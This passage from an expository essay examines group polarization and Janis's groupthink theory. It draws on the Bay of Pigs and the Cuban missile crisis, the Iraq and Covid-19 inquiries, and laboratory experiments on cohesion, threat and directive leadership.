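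The tournament shows that cohesion doesn't have to make a group less accurate. But the members of the elite teams had already forecast well, so part of those teams' success came from selection. The ordinary teams are better evidence for the effect of working together, because the researchers formed them at random. However, the researchers did not group people by shared ideology, and they advised teams on how to disagree constructively. We therefore can't infer from the tournament how a team of committed allies would perform without such advice.

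### Which conditions researchers have tested

The groups that avoided polarization differed in many ways from those that didn't, and researchers have separated only some of these differences. They have varied membership most often. Courts randomly assign judges to mixed and uniform panels, and the first Finnish experiment randomly assigned citizens to mixed and uniform groups. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* describes a field experiment on US fiscal policy that randomly assigned people to groups that varied in composition. Its results were inconsistent with Sunstein's law, and the changes in opinion looked more like the persuasion that advocates of deliberation hope for. Judges became more moderate on mixed panels, but citizens in like-minded groups did not reliably polarize when they had good conditions for discussion.

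The second Finnish experiment makes moderation combined with rules the best-supported protection for a group that already agrees. Because it varied the two together, it does not show whether the moderator or the rules produced the effect. The 2023 review also raises the concern that facilitators may convey what the organizers hope to see.

There is less evidence that balanced briefing works on its own. According to Fishkin and colleagues, when organizers of deliberative polls gave some people only the information, their opinions changed little or not at all. In the DeepMind experiment, participants read a neutral briefing before they talked, and the one-sided groups still became more extreme. A briefing may still help when the discussion is moderated.

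Random recruitment is only correlated with less polarization, and even that correlation is doubtful. In the 2023 review, studies of self-selected volunteers reported less polarization as often as studies of random samples did. Random recruitment may matter because it usually brings in people who disagree. If so, a like-minded community could get much of the benefit by inviting critics, without a lottery.

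Luskin and colleagues also suspect that avoiding votes and group decisions helps, because people who need to agree have a reason to join an emerging majority. This matches the broad pattern, since the Colorado groups, the juries and the judges all had to decide something, while participants in deliberative polls did not. But Myers and Bishop's students became more extreme without having to agree, so a required decision can't be the whole explanation. Luskin and colleagues say there is little systematic evidence on individual design features.

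Feedback is the least tested of these protections. Everyone in the forecasting tournament received scores, including people working alone, so comparing teams with individuals doesn't show what scoring contributed. Feedback is also the hardest to apply to questions of value, because no later event will show that a group was overconfident in its moral view.

That leaves moderation and a fair hearing for the other side, and someone has to decide what is fair. Sunstein argued in 1999 that a deliberating group needs a range of reasonable views, but that nobody can specify the right range without already making some judgment about the question under discussion. Fishkin and colleagues had experts with opposing perspectives check their briefing material. If a like-minded community writes its own, it may leave out objections that none of its members takes seriously.

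## The Bay of Pigs and other cases attributed to groupthink

Janis built his theory of groupthink on historical cases because he could not run randomized experiments on cabinet meetings. He began with the Bay of Pigs. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, he wondered how President Kennedy and his advisers had fallen for the CIA's plan. He suggested in a seminar that they might have behaved like the ordinary groups he studied, whose members sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity. He then looked for the same pattern in other policy disasters, including the failure to protect Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

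### Janis's chain of causes

Janis set out the full theory in a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. He thought that groupthink requires a cohesive group but that cohesion alone doesn't cause it. The group must also have organizational faults or face a stressful situation. The faults are isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes his own preference, no set method for weighing options, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The stress may come from an outside threat, a recent failure, or a choice that seems to have no good answer.

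Under these conditions, members support each other when they should be criticizing each other. As Janis explained in *Groupthink*, an early draft of an article, agreement helps them stay calm and keep their self-esteem while they share responsibility for a grave decision. Their wish for agreement produces eight symptoms, and the symptoms lead to six defects in how they decide:

- They consider only a few options, often just two.
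- They don't reexamine their favorite after learning of new risks.
- They don't look for hidden advantages in the options they rejected, or for ways to make those options cheaper.
- They don't consult experts in their own organizations.
- They pay attention to facts that favor their choice and ignore the rest.
- They make no plans for what to do if something goes wrong.

These defects make a bad outcome more likely but don't guarantee one.

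Janis expected members of a close group to worry less about being punished for speaking up, because they feel accepted. But they also come to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes must be sound, so they stop thinking critically without deciding to. By this definition, an adviser who knows he disagrees but keeps quiet to protect his position is not a typical case of groupthink.

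### How Kennedy came to approve the invasion

Kennedy inherited the plan from President Eisenhower, who in 1960 had authorized the CIA to train Cuban exiles, with a proposed budget of $4.4 million. By the time of the invasion, the budget had reached $45 million, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that publishes declassified records. On January 19, 1961, the day before Kennedy took office, Eisenhower urged him to continue the effort and speed it up. At that time, the plan was to land the exiles near the port of Trinidad, where they could hold a beachhead and encourage Cubans to rise against Fidel Castro.

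The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, evaluated this plan on February 3. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* contains their much-quoted conclusion that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success," along with many reservations. The Chiefs wrote that success would depend on a sizable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that without either the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. They knew the exiles' fighting ability only from second- and third-hand reports. The force had no training in amphibious landings, and its supplies would be inadequate against even moderate, determined resistance. They also warned that the air strikes could fail if Castro had jets.

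Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said that he had meant "fair" as a warning, like a grade of C on a test. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, recounts that the Chiefs put the odds at roughly three in ten, but the report gave no number. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled reading the phrase as Gray intended. David Shoup, commandant of the Marine Corps, thought the plan should have worked. The plan's supporters repeatedly quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the invasion.

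Kennedy knew about the disagreements. According to a chronology posted by the A-Mark Foundation, he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, twice in early February whether the departments had settled their differences, and said he wanted to hear about any that remained. Bundy replied that the CIA and the Defense Department were enthusiastic but that the State Department was much less so. On February 18, Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued for delay.

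On March 11, Kennedy said he was willing to go ahead, but not with a plan that involved the United States so openly. Four days later, the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, a sparsely populated swamp about 100 miles west of Trinidad. It had an airstrip long enough for bombers, so air support could appear to come from inside Cuba. The Chiefs called the new site feasible but preferred Trinidad, and warned that the new site's remoteness might limit local support. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of a later inquiry, one participant said there was no real plan at this stage, "only concepts", because there had been no time to develop one.

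The new site also meant that the exiles could no longer count on retreating into the Escambray mountains, near Trinidad, to fight as guerrillas if the landing failed. That option had made the invasion more acceptable to Kennedy. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, an overview of its published records on Cuba, describes a meeting on March 29 at which he asked whether the exiles could still become guerrillas if they failed. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the plan, replied that the whole force would have to withdraw.

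On April 4, Senator William Fulbright, a guest at a meeting of Kennedy's advisers, spoke out against the invasion. According to Gray's notes, Rusk opposed it too, while McNamara and two State Department officials, Adolf Berle and Thomas Mann, approved. Two days later, Rusk told the president that the plan was as good as anyone could devise.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected in writing. In February, he warned Kennedy that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised its role. On April 5, he wrote that he opposed the landing because Castro was probably too strong for a single blow to topple and the evidence that Cubans would rise up was inconclusive. He feared a long war that might end with the United States sending in the Marines. But he concluded only that the risks of going ahead "slightly outweigh" those of abandoning the plan. By April 10,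 he was advising Kennedy on limiting the political damage, writing, "When lies must be told, they should be told by subordinate officials." He later admitted that he had asked only a few timid questions at the meetings, and he bitterly reproached himself for it.

A telegram on April 13 removed most of Kennedy's remaining doubts. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the chief military planner, had inspected the exiles and reported that he shared their leaders' confidence.

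### Three days in April

On April 15, exile pilots bombed Cuban airfields but left part of Castro's air force intact. They were supposed to attack again on April 17, the morning of the landing, but Kennedy postponed the strike for political reasons, on Rusk's advice. Two CIA officials objected, and Rusk offered to let them speak to the president, but they decided there was no point.

On the morning of the landing, Cuban aircraft sank two supply ships and drove the others out to sea. Jet trainers did the most damage to the exiles' bombers, although the Chiefs had mentioned jets only as a possibility. On April 19, six unmarked US Navy jets were supposed to protect the exiles' bombers for one hour, but the two groups missed each other because someone had overlooked the time difference between Cuba and the bombers' base in Nicaragua.

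The exiles surrendered around two that afternoon. The State Department's *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961) names a shortage of ammunition as the immediate cause. Of about 1,400 exiles, more than 100 died and nearly 1,200 became prisoners. The Chiefs had estimated Castro's army at 32,000, including police, with at least 200,000 militia.

### Matching the symptoms to the record

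The table matches each of Janis's eight symptoms to an event. He supplied every example except the second, because he illustrated that symptom only with Vietnam and Pearl Harbor.

| Symptom | Event |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Advisers believed they could hide the US role even after newspapers reported the preparations. |
| Explaining away warnings | Supporters quoted "fair chance", which Gray meant as a warning, as a point in the plan's favor. |
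| Belief in the group's own morality | After Fulbright spoke, Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions. |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Advisers assumed that old bombers could destroy Castro's air force and that his army was weak. |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once, and didn't call on Schlesinger when he asked the others to vote. |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger kept his main objections out of the meetings. |
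| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara had different assumptions about the plan but didn't compare them. |
| Self-appointed "mindguards", who shield the group from bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, and Rusk didn't pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. |

The documents support the last of these fairly well. One of the three outsiders, Rusk's deputy Chester Bowles, called the plan "profoundly disturbing" in a memorandum to Rusk on March 31. The American Social History Project summarizes his reasons as international law, the risk of failure and world opinion.

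The first symptom fits less well. Schlesinger told Kennedy in writing that the world would blame the United States. According to Gray's notes for April 6, Kennedy wanted to be able to deny involvement but recognized that others would accuse the United States anyway. He may have underestimated the damage from being blamed, but he didn't expect American involvement to stay secret.

The claim of false unanimity is also doubtful. If Gray is right, Secretary of State Rusk opposed the plan in front of the president two weeks before the landing. But according to the State Department's summary, only Fulbright opposed it at the April 4 meeting. Gray wrote his notes on May 9, after the invasion had failed, when people had reason to remember their own doubts and perhaps each other's. But earlier records also show Rusk resisting the plan, and nobody disputes that Fulbright spoke against it.

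Schlesinger's silence is the best evidence of self-censorship, but it does not quite fit Janis's definition of groupthink, because he still disagreed with the plan. He wrote down his objections but kept quiet in the meetings, which is closer to what Asch's participants did when they could see the right line but named the wrong one.

The case only partly fits the preconditions for groupthink. Secrecy isolated the group, and Bissell's warning that he couldn't hold the exiles together much beyond early April put it under pressure. But the administration was less than three months old, and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had held his post since Eisenhower's presidency. The advisers may have admired Kennedy and enjoyed working for him, but a group so new is an odd example of the strong cohesion the theory depends on. Kennedy also doesn't neatly fit the role of a leader who imposed his view,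 since Janis himself thought that Kennedy asked more skeptical questions than anyone else.

### Political costs and misleading advice

In 1998, the Stanford psychologist Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis did not have. He concluded that the wish to preserve cohesion had mattered less than Janis thought. He argued that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and especially wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations.

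Much in the records on Cuba supports this. Kennedy didn't want an open war, but he also didn't want to disband the exiles and be accused of wasting perhaps the last good chance to remove Castro. A smaller, more deniable invasion seemed to avoid both losses. This motive explains the changes that weakened the plan: the move to a remote swamp, the landing before dawn and the postponement of the second air strike. Conformity explains them less well, because a president who went along with his experts would have approved the Trinidad plan.

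Kennedy also had bad information. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, investigated the operation for almost six months. The National Security Archive quotes his finding that the agency had no intelligence evidence that Cubans in significant numbers "could or would join the invaders", although the plan depended on an uprising. Kirkpatrick thought CIA officials had misled the White House about the chances of success and should have told the president to halt the operation. Bissell's office disputed his conclusions.

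A separate inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor criticized the Joint Chiefs for seeming to approve the final plan despite their reservations. Its members included Dulles and Robert Kennedy, who were not neutral about who should be blamed.

After interviewing participants and reading newly declassified documents, the historian Piero Gleijeses (1995) concluded that the CIA and the White House each wrongly assumed they were speaking the same language. The misreading of "fair chance" is a small example. Two organizations can misunderstand each other this way even if their members are strangers with no wish to agree.

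On these accounts, quarrelsome advisers might have made the same decision. The remedies would also differ, because more open debate among Kennedy's advisers would have done little to correct a false estimate that none of them could check. An independent numerical assessment of the odds might have corrected it.

### What can be said for Janis

Misleading advice explains what the advisers believed, but not why they failed to question it. The Chiefs' reservations were in a report that officials kept citing, yet nobody seems to have asked what "fair" meant. The guerrilla option is more puzzling. Taylor's inquiry found that the president and his senior officials were "greatly influenced" by the belief that the exiles could become guerrillas if they lost the beachhead. Yet Bissell had told Kennedy on March 29 that the exiles would have to withdraw in that case. If both accounts are right, the advisers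 relied on a fallback after the man in charge of the plan had said it was not available. A wish to keep the plan intact could explain this, but so could confusion, since the plan was changing every few days.

Kramer's explanation is also compatible with some of what Janis described. When a president has a political stake in a decision, his staff have a reason to unite behind him. Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help him. That is pressure to conform, even if the president's motive was political and the pressure came more from loyalty to him than from cohesion among his advisers.

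Other scholars still find the idea useful. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) compares Kennedy's advisers with President Nixon's and suggests that both groups developed a "runaway norm". This explanation resembles the social comparison account of group polarization.

But suppressed dissent probably didn't decide the outcome. Kennedy went ahead after hearing Fulbright's objections and Rusk's doubts and receiving Schlesinger's memorandum. If Schlesinger had read his memorandum aloud, the advisers would have heard that the risks slightly favored stopping. That might have encouraged others to speak, as a single ally encouraged Asch's participants, but it might equally have just given Kennedy one more doubt to weigh against the drawbacks of canceling.

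### The missile crisis and Janis's nine procedures

In October 1962, US spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy gathered much the same advisers, who debated air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade for several days before he announced the blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

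Janis thought Kennedy had learned from 1961. Robert Kennedy later recalled that the president stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak freely, and that the group split up to write rival proposals and criticize each other's drafts. From this case and the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, Janis drew nine recommendations:

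1. The leader asks every member to be a critic, and accepts criticism of his own views.
2. Whoever assigns the task doesn't state a preference at the start.
3. The organization sets up several groups, under different leaders, to work on the same question.
4. Members discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report back what they hear.
5. Outside experts take turns attending meetings and challenge the members' views.
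6. At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group compares options.
7. If a rival is involved, the group spends a substantial block of time on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
8. The group sometimes divides into subgroups under different chairmen, then meets again to work out the differences.
9. After a preliminary agreement, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting where everyone states any remaining doubts.

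The fourth procedure would have required Rusk to report Bowles's objections. The sixth has weaker support, because in experiments an appointed critic has generally helped less than someone who sincerely disagrees. Janis acknowledged that open criticism can cause delay and resentment, and that consulting more people increases the risk of leaks, which were a serious concern in both Cuban decisions.

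Comparing the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis is more informative than studying a single failure because Kennedy's advisers were mostly the same people, so their intelligence and personalities can't explain the different outcomes. But much else had changed. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy had reason to distrust expert assurances. The missiles were visible in photographs, while the Cuban uprising had been a guess, and no agency had spent a year promoting one solution. The outcome also depended on Khrushchev. If he had refused to back down and war had followed, historians might now study the missile crisis meetings for signs of groupthink.

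Beckner, in *Decision-Making during Crisis*, added Kennedy's decisions on Vietnam to the comparison and found that more groupthink tended to go with a poorer decision process. Some of that link may be built into the theory, because a coder can count advisers' failure to consult any outsider both as a sign of groupthink and as a flaw in the process.

### Findings of groupthink on Iraq and Covid-19

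In July 2004, the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used Janis's term to explain why American intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programs to build weapons of mass destruction. It found that analysts, collectors and managers shared a presumption that the programs existed and were growing, which led them to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and ignore or play down evidence against it. The committee named four features of groupthink: considering few alternatives, gathering information selectively, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collective rationalization. It also found that the agencies had not used their formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as "red teams" that argue the opposing case. But the agencies employed thousands of people in separate organizations, some of whom disagreed in writing about Iraq's nuclear program.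 Many of their mistakes look more like correlated error than groupthink, since analysts in different agencies shared sources and started from the same assumption.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans concentrated on influenza. It found that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, that outsiders did too little to oversee and challenge them, and that groupthink often undermined their advice. Ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't question it enough, the report found. The inquiry recommended that red teams from outside government regularly test the plans. These flaws in how the government organized advice justify the recommendation whether or not the advisers were a cohesive group. Showing groupthink in Janis's sense would also require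 evidence that particular people had doubts about the focus on influenza and dropped them for the sake of agreement.

### What case reports cannot show

Janis chose most of his cases because they had failed, and both inquiries began with a failure. Reading the documents more carefully can't correct for that selection. Suppose a government makes 200 major decisions, 40 of which fail, and a historian finds symptoms of groupthink in 30 of the 40. How strongly this links groupthink to failure depends on how common the same symptoms were in the 160 successes, which nobody studied.

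| Successes that also showed symptoms | Failure rate with symptoms | Failure rate without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of 160 | 20% | 20% |
| 40 of 160 | 43% | 8% |

In the first row, the symptoms don't predict failure, while in the second, decisions with symptoms fail more than five times as often as those without them. In both rows, a historian who reads only about the failures finds symptoms in 75% of them. Janis's two successes, the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan, begin to provide the missing comparison, but they are too few to show which row is closer to the truth, and he chose them knowing how they had ended.

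Knowing the outcome also affects what analysts count as a symptom of groupthink. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Husband Kimmel learned that his intelligence staff had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers. He joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, a landmark near his base. Janis treated the joke as characteristic of groupthink. If the carriers had been in port in Japan, few historians would have recorded the joke, and those who did might have called it a sign of calm under pressure. Robert Kennedy's instruction to Schlesinger could likewise have passed for an ordinary request for loyalty to a decision if the invasion had succeeded.

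Participants also describe the decision in hindsight. Schlesinger described the "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus" in a memoir he wrote after the disaster, when the objections he had not voiced seemed much more important. The memorandum he wrote at the time of the decision was far less certain.

Laboratory tests avoid the first problem because the experimenter forms the groups before anyone knows how they will perform. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews these tests alongside the historical cases. Researchers could reduce the second problem in historical cases by asking coders to rate records of meetings without telling them how the decision turned out. That would be hard to arrange for the Bay of Pigs, since most people qualified to judge the records already know what happened.

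## How the groupthink theory has fared when tested

Janis's cases show how groupthink could produce a disaster, but not how often it does. Some researchers have tested the theory by coding sets of government decisions with a common method, and others by trying to create groupthink in the laboratory. Janis made little use of the laboratory work, and Aldag and Fuller (1993) note in *Beyond Fiasco* that his 1989 book on policymaking cites none of the experiments.

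### Coding historical decisions

In 1979, Philip Tetlock compared three decisions that Janis blamed on groupthink (the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) with two that Janis considered successes (the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis). He analyzed what the leading decision-makers said in public. If Janis was right, leaders in the failures should have described the issues more simplistically, praised their own side more and disparaged their opponents more. The first two predictions held, but the third did not. Tetlock suspected that public statements were not sensitive enough to detect hostility to opponents. They may also be a poor test of the other two predictions, since a president defending a war has reasons to simplify and to praise his allies however he reached the decision.

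In 1992, Tetlock and four colleagues tried to study the meetings more directly. According to Esser, they studied ten decisions: the seven Janis had analyzed and three more he had mentioned as candidates. They used a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. The coders worked from historians' accounts, and the researchers compared each group's profile with those of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal careful one.

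The profiles matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. Of the three new ones, only the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany looked like groupthink. President Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship captured by Cambodian forces, did not, and neither did President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Iran mission failed, so the coders did not find groupthink in every failure.

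The researchers then estimated the strength of each link in Janis's chain. They found strong links between faults in how a group was organized and led and the wish for agreement, between that wish and the symptoms, and between the symptoms and defective decision-making. Cohesion and stressful circumstances had only weak links to the wish for agreement, and the researchers suggested a simpler theory without them. But ten decisions are very few for a model with this many links, and the historians knew how each decision had turned out. A historian who thinks a president bullied his advisers will probably describe both a domineering leader and silent doubters, so the link between the two may partly reflect that historian's opinion.

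In his 1989 reanalysis of Janis's cases, Clark McCauley also failed to find that cohesion predicted groupthink. He counted the quick agreement that the missile crisis required a military response as groupthink, and treated the debate that led to the blockade as a separate, careful decision. That gave him six groupthink decisions and two careful ones. In all eight cases, the group was cohesive and under threat, so neither condition distinguished the groupthink decisions from the careful ones. Janis thought cohesion was necessary but not sufficient, so this result doesn't count against him. Testing his claim requires some groups that lack cohesion.

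McCauley's other six preconditions predicted groupthink somewhat better. By Aldag and Fuller's count, they were present in 21 of 36 possible instances in the groupthink decisions (58%) and 5 of 12 in the careful ones (42%). Without Watergate, where all six were present, the groupthink figure drops to 50%. The best predictors were isolation, a leader who promoted his own preference, and members with similar backgrounds. McCauley also concluded that in two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members went along in public without being privately convinced, which fits Schlesinger's silence.

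Janis helped to test the last step of his theory, that flawed decision-making leads to bad outcomes. In 1987, he, Gregory Herek and Paul Huth studied 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. They scored each for seven defects in decision-making and, separately, for how well it turned out. Decisions with more defects had worse results for American interests and increased international conflict more. Because the outcomes varied, the study avoids the main weakness of examining only disasters. But the finding is a correlation, and harder crises may lead to both more defects and worse outcomes.

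Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow (1996) re-examined the same 19 crises to find out where the defects came from. The leader's style and the group's working habits predicted errors in handling information better than situational pressures such as stress or a short deadline. The agreement with the 1992 study is encouraging, but these projects drew on a small, overlapping set of American foreign policy decisions.

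Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead studied the jury in the carmaker John DeLorean's drug trafficking trial. They found five of Janis's seven preconditions for groupthink, including cohesion, but no symptoms of groupthink and no defects in how the jury decided. The other two preconditions were absent because no leader pushed a preference and the jury followed a methodical procedure. Neck and Moorhead gave most of the credit to the procedure.

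### Directive leaders in the laboratory

Matie Flowers tested the effects of leadership and cohesion in 1977. Teams of four students discussed a school with money troubles, a possible strike and a teacher who could no longer cope. Flowers trained some leaders to invite ideas and others to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. Some teams were friends and others were strangers. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could count how many of these facts came up in the discussion.

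Teams with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer facts. Teams of friends did no worse than teams of strangers. Members of teams with directive leaders did not report feeling less free to express their opinions, so a questionnaire about openness would not have revealed the problem. Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions, so the experiment shows only that directive leaders narrowed the discussion.

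Later experiments mostly agree that leaders can restrict a group's discussion. In Carrie Leana's 1985 study, teams deciding which employees a company should lay off discussed fewer options under directive leaders and tended to accept the leader's choice. In 1982, Eugene Fodor and Terry Smith found that groups shared less information when their leader had a strong need for power. A 1994 experiment by Richardson found more self-censorship under directive leaders. The exception is a 1986 study by Moorhead and John Montanari, in which groups whose leaders promoted a preference discouraged dissent but considered more alternatives.

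Aldag and Fuller object that some of this is true almost by definition, because a group would be expected to consider fewer solutions when the experimenter tells its leader to push one. The objection is fair for counts of solutions but weaker for other measures. Telling a leader to push a solution doesn't require the other members to withhold relevant facts. And in Leana's groups, members accepted the directive leader's solution while privately agreeing with it less, which is evidence that the leader had silenced disagreement and not merely saved time.

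### Whether cohesion makes groups decide badly

Cohesion is central to Janis's theory, but experiments have supported its role much less than that of leadership. The table shows how researchers made some groups more cohesive than others and what effect this had.

| Experiment | Source of cohesion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 1977 | Members were friends | None |
| Courtright, 1978 | Members heard that they were compatible | Less disagreement, when told to limit debate |
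| Fodor and Smith, 1982 | A possible reward for the best group | None |
| Callaway and Esser, 1984 | Members heard that they were compatible | None in the planned analysis |
| Leana, 1985 | Fifteen weeks of working together in class | More information shared, less self-censorship |
| Moorhead and Montanari, 1986 | Cohesion that teams already had | Less self-censorship, more alternatives discussed |
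| Turner and colleagues, 1992 | Group names and a list of similarities | Less self-censorship, but poor decisions under threat |

In three of the seven experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. This is the opposite of what the list of symptoms predicts, but it fits Janis's remark that people in a close group worry less about being punished for speaking.

The last experiment in the table is the most informative, because the researchers varied both cohesion and threat. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Marlene Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues put 180 students into groups of three. The cohesive groups wore name tags with a group name and spent five minutes listing what they had in common. The others listed their differences. To create a threat, the researchers placed a video camera in the room and said that if a group functioned badly, they would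 show its recording in university and corporate training classes.

The groups had to advise on an assembly line where work piled up at the station of an aging employee named Joe. Coders rated the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1, because the case stated that none were available. Removing Joe, the solution groups tend to settle on, scored 3. Rotating everyone between stations each hour scored 7. The table shows the average ratings.

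| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive groups | 3.40 | 2.39 |
| Other groups | 2.32 | 3.87 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would expect. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, and threatened groups without cohesion did best. Averaged over the two threat conditions, cohesive groups scored about 2.9 and the others about 3.1. An experiment that ignored threat would therefore have found almost no effect of cohesion, even though cohesion apparently helped groups that weren't threatened and harmed those that were. This makes the earlier studies that found no effect weaker evidence against Janis than they first seem.

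The experiment supports the beginning and end of the chain better than the middle. The cohesive, threatened groups did not report the most symptoms of groupthink, and they remembered as many facts and listed as many alternatives as the others. Members may have failed to recognize their own faults, but if so, researchers can't use their reports to confirm the theory. Students in the cohesive groups also didn't rate their groups as more cohesive on the original questions, though a second experiment with 72 students found the expected difference using better scales.

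In a third experiment, Turner and colleagues made all 41 groups cohesive and gave some of the threatened ones an excuse for failure. The excuse was background music, which the researchers described as distracting and announced on a sign visible to the camera. In a pretest, the music had made no difference to performance.

| Cohesive groups | Average rating | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 3.66 | 20 |
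| Threat | 2.17 | 26 |
| Threat and an excuse | 3.68 | 29 |

The excuse removed the whole effect of the threat. Turner and colleagues conclude that members of a threatened group try to protect its image, and that this interferes with solving the problem. The threatened groups took longer than the unthreatened ones, so haste can't explain their poor decisions. If the researchers are right, some of Janis's remedies could backfire. Although they did not test this, an outside expert or a devil's advocate who makes the group feel under attack may increase its need to defend itself.

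Other studies give some support to the idea that cohesion does harm only when combined with something else. In Courtright's experiment, cohesive groups that were told to cooperate and limit debate voiced the least disagreement, though their solutions were no worse. Callaway and Esser reanalyzed their own data using members' ratings of cohesion. Groups of medium cohesion made the best decisions, and highly cohesive groups without a proper procedure made the worst. Researchers who regroup their data after seeing no effect are more likely to find one by chance, so this result needs a new test.

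### Liking each other and caring about the task

A group can be cohesive because its members like one another or because they are committed to the same task. Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined the laboratory tests to see whether the difference mattered. They found no significant overall effect of cohesion on decision quality. Esser, who counts nine studies in the analysis, says the data suggest that cohesion may go with poorer decisions when it is based on members liking one another and the group is large. Cohesion based on commitment to the task or pride in the group did not show that pattern.

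Nine studies are too few to establish this firmly. They differed in many ways besides the type of cohesion, and any of those differences could have produced the pattern. It is still plausible, because someone who mainly wants her group's plan to work has a reason to criticize it, but she may hold back if she cares more about staying on good terms with her colleagues.

Watergate shows that cohesion can silence people even when it isn't based on liking. Bertram Raven found in 1974 that Nixon's aides were not a close group of friends, and some disliked each other, but they all badly wanted to belong. Janis replied that the inner circle of five was closer than Raven had claimed. If researchers can count affection, loyalty to a leader and ambition as cohesion, they will find cohesion in almost any group that fails.

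The evidence does not show that cohesion by itself makes groups decide badly. Cohesion may have that effect when members also lack a sound procedure for making decisions or feel that the group's reputation is at risk. Laboratory experiments can't settle the question, because the cohesion they create with name tags and five minutes of conversation is much weaker than the kind that develops over years of working and living among the same people.

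### Symptoms that do not appear together

Aldag and Fuller mainly criticized the theory as a whole. They knew of no study that had tested the full model, or whose results were all consistent with it. They also found no rigorous evidence that the symptoms of groupthink cluster together.

Attempts to measure the eight symptoms of groupthink have gone poorly. Moorhead and Montanari wrote a questionnaire covering all eight, but the answers from 197 people fell into only four clusters. A commercial questionnaire, the Groupthink Index, has five questions for each symptom. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, researchers usually want at least 0.7. The whole index reached 0.70 in Richardson's data, but the scores for individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. Turner and colleagues found that most symptoms were only weakly correlated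 with one another. In their first experiment, people who censored themselves more were, if anything, slightly less inclined to rationalize the group's choice.

A defender can read the theory more loosely and say a group has groupthink if it shows several of the symptoms. Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer proposed something similar, comparing groupthink to a medical syndrome. Some symptoms can't appear in every group, since a group with no enemy has nobody to stereotype. But Janis rejected the looser reading in 1989, writing that nearly all the symptoms had to be present, along with the preconditions and the defects. Aldag and Fuller add that belief in a decision and pressure to agree occur in most groups, and may be useful when the majority is right. Self-censorship and mindguards are better signs of groupthink because they are less common in groups that function well.

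The looser reading also makes the theory hard to refute. Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and twice as many supported groupthink as contradicted it. The ratio rose in the final day before the launch, but Aldag and Fuller reply that any group looks more united as it nears a decision. None of the 88 statements concerned the group's cohesion, which Janis considered essential.

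### Baron's reply and a friendly group with a mission

Robert Baron, whose experiment found that paying people for accuracy increased conformity on a hard task, accepted in 2005 that most tests had not supported Janis's preconditions. But he thought this was because the symptoms of groupthink are so common that groups show them with or without cohesion. A comparison between cohesive groups and other groups will find little difference if both suppress dissent. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, cites him for the view that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis described.

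Baron proposed three conditions of his own: members identify with the group, they can tell which view prevails in it, and they lack confidence in their ability to judge the question. People can identify with a group without liking its members.

Earlier experiments fit Baron's view fairly well. Asch's participants were not close friends, but many still gave answers they could see were wrong. In the pilot experiment, nearly all the groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate still chose wrongly. But if nearly every group shows the symptoms, few comparisons between groups could prove Baron wrong. His three conditions make the view easier to test, because an experimenter can vary each of them.

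Suppose the staff of a small charity like each other and believe strongly in its work. Janis would consider them at risk of groupthink, particularly if the director states her preferences early. Aldag and Fuller's criticism implies that the staff's friendliness predicts very little. A visitor who noticed that they were sure of their moral purpose could not infer that they also hid their doubts or ignored bad news. She would have to check for each separately, and might find that trust made the staff unusually frank.

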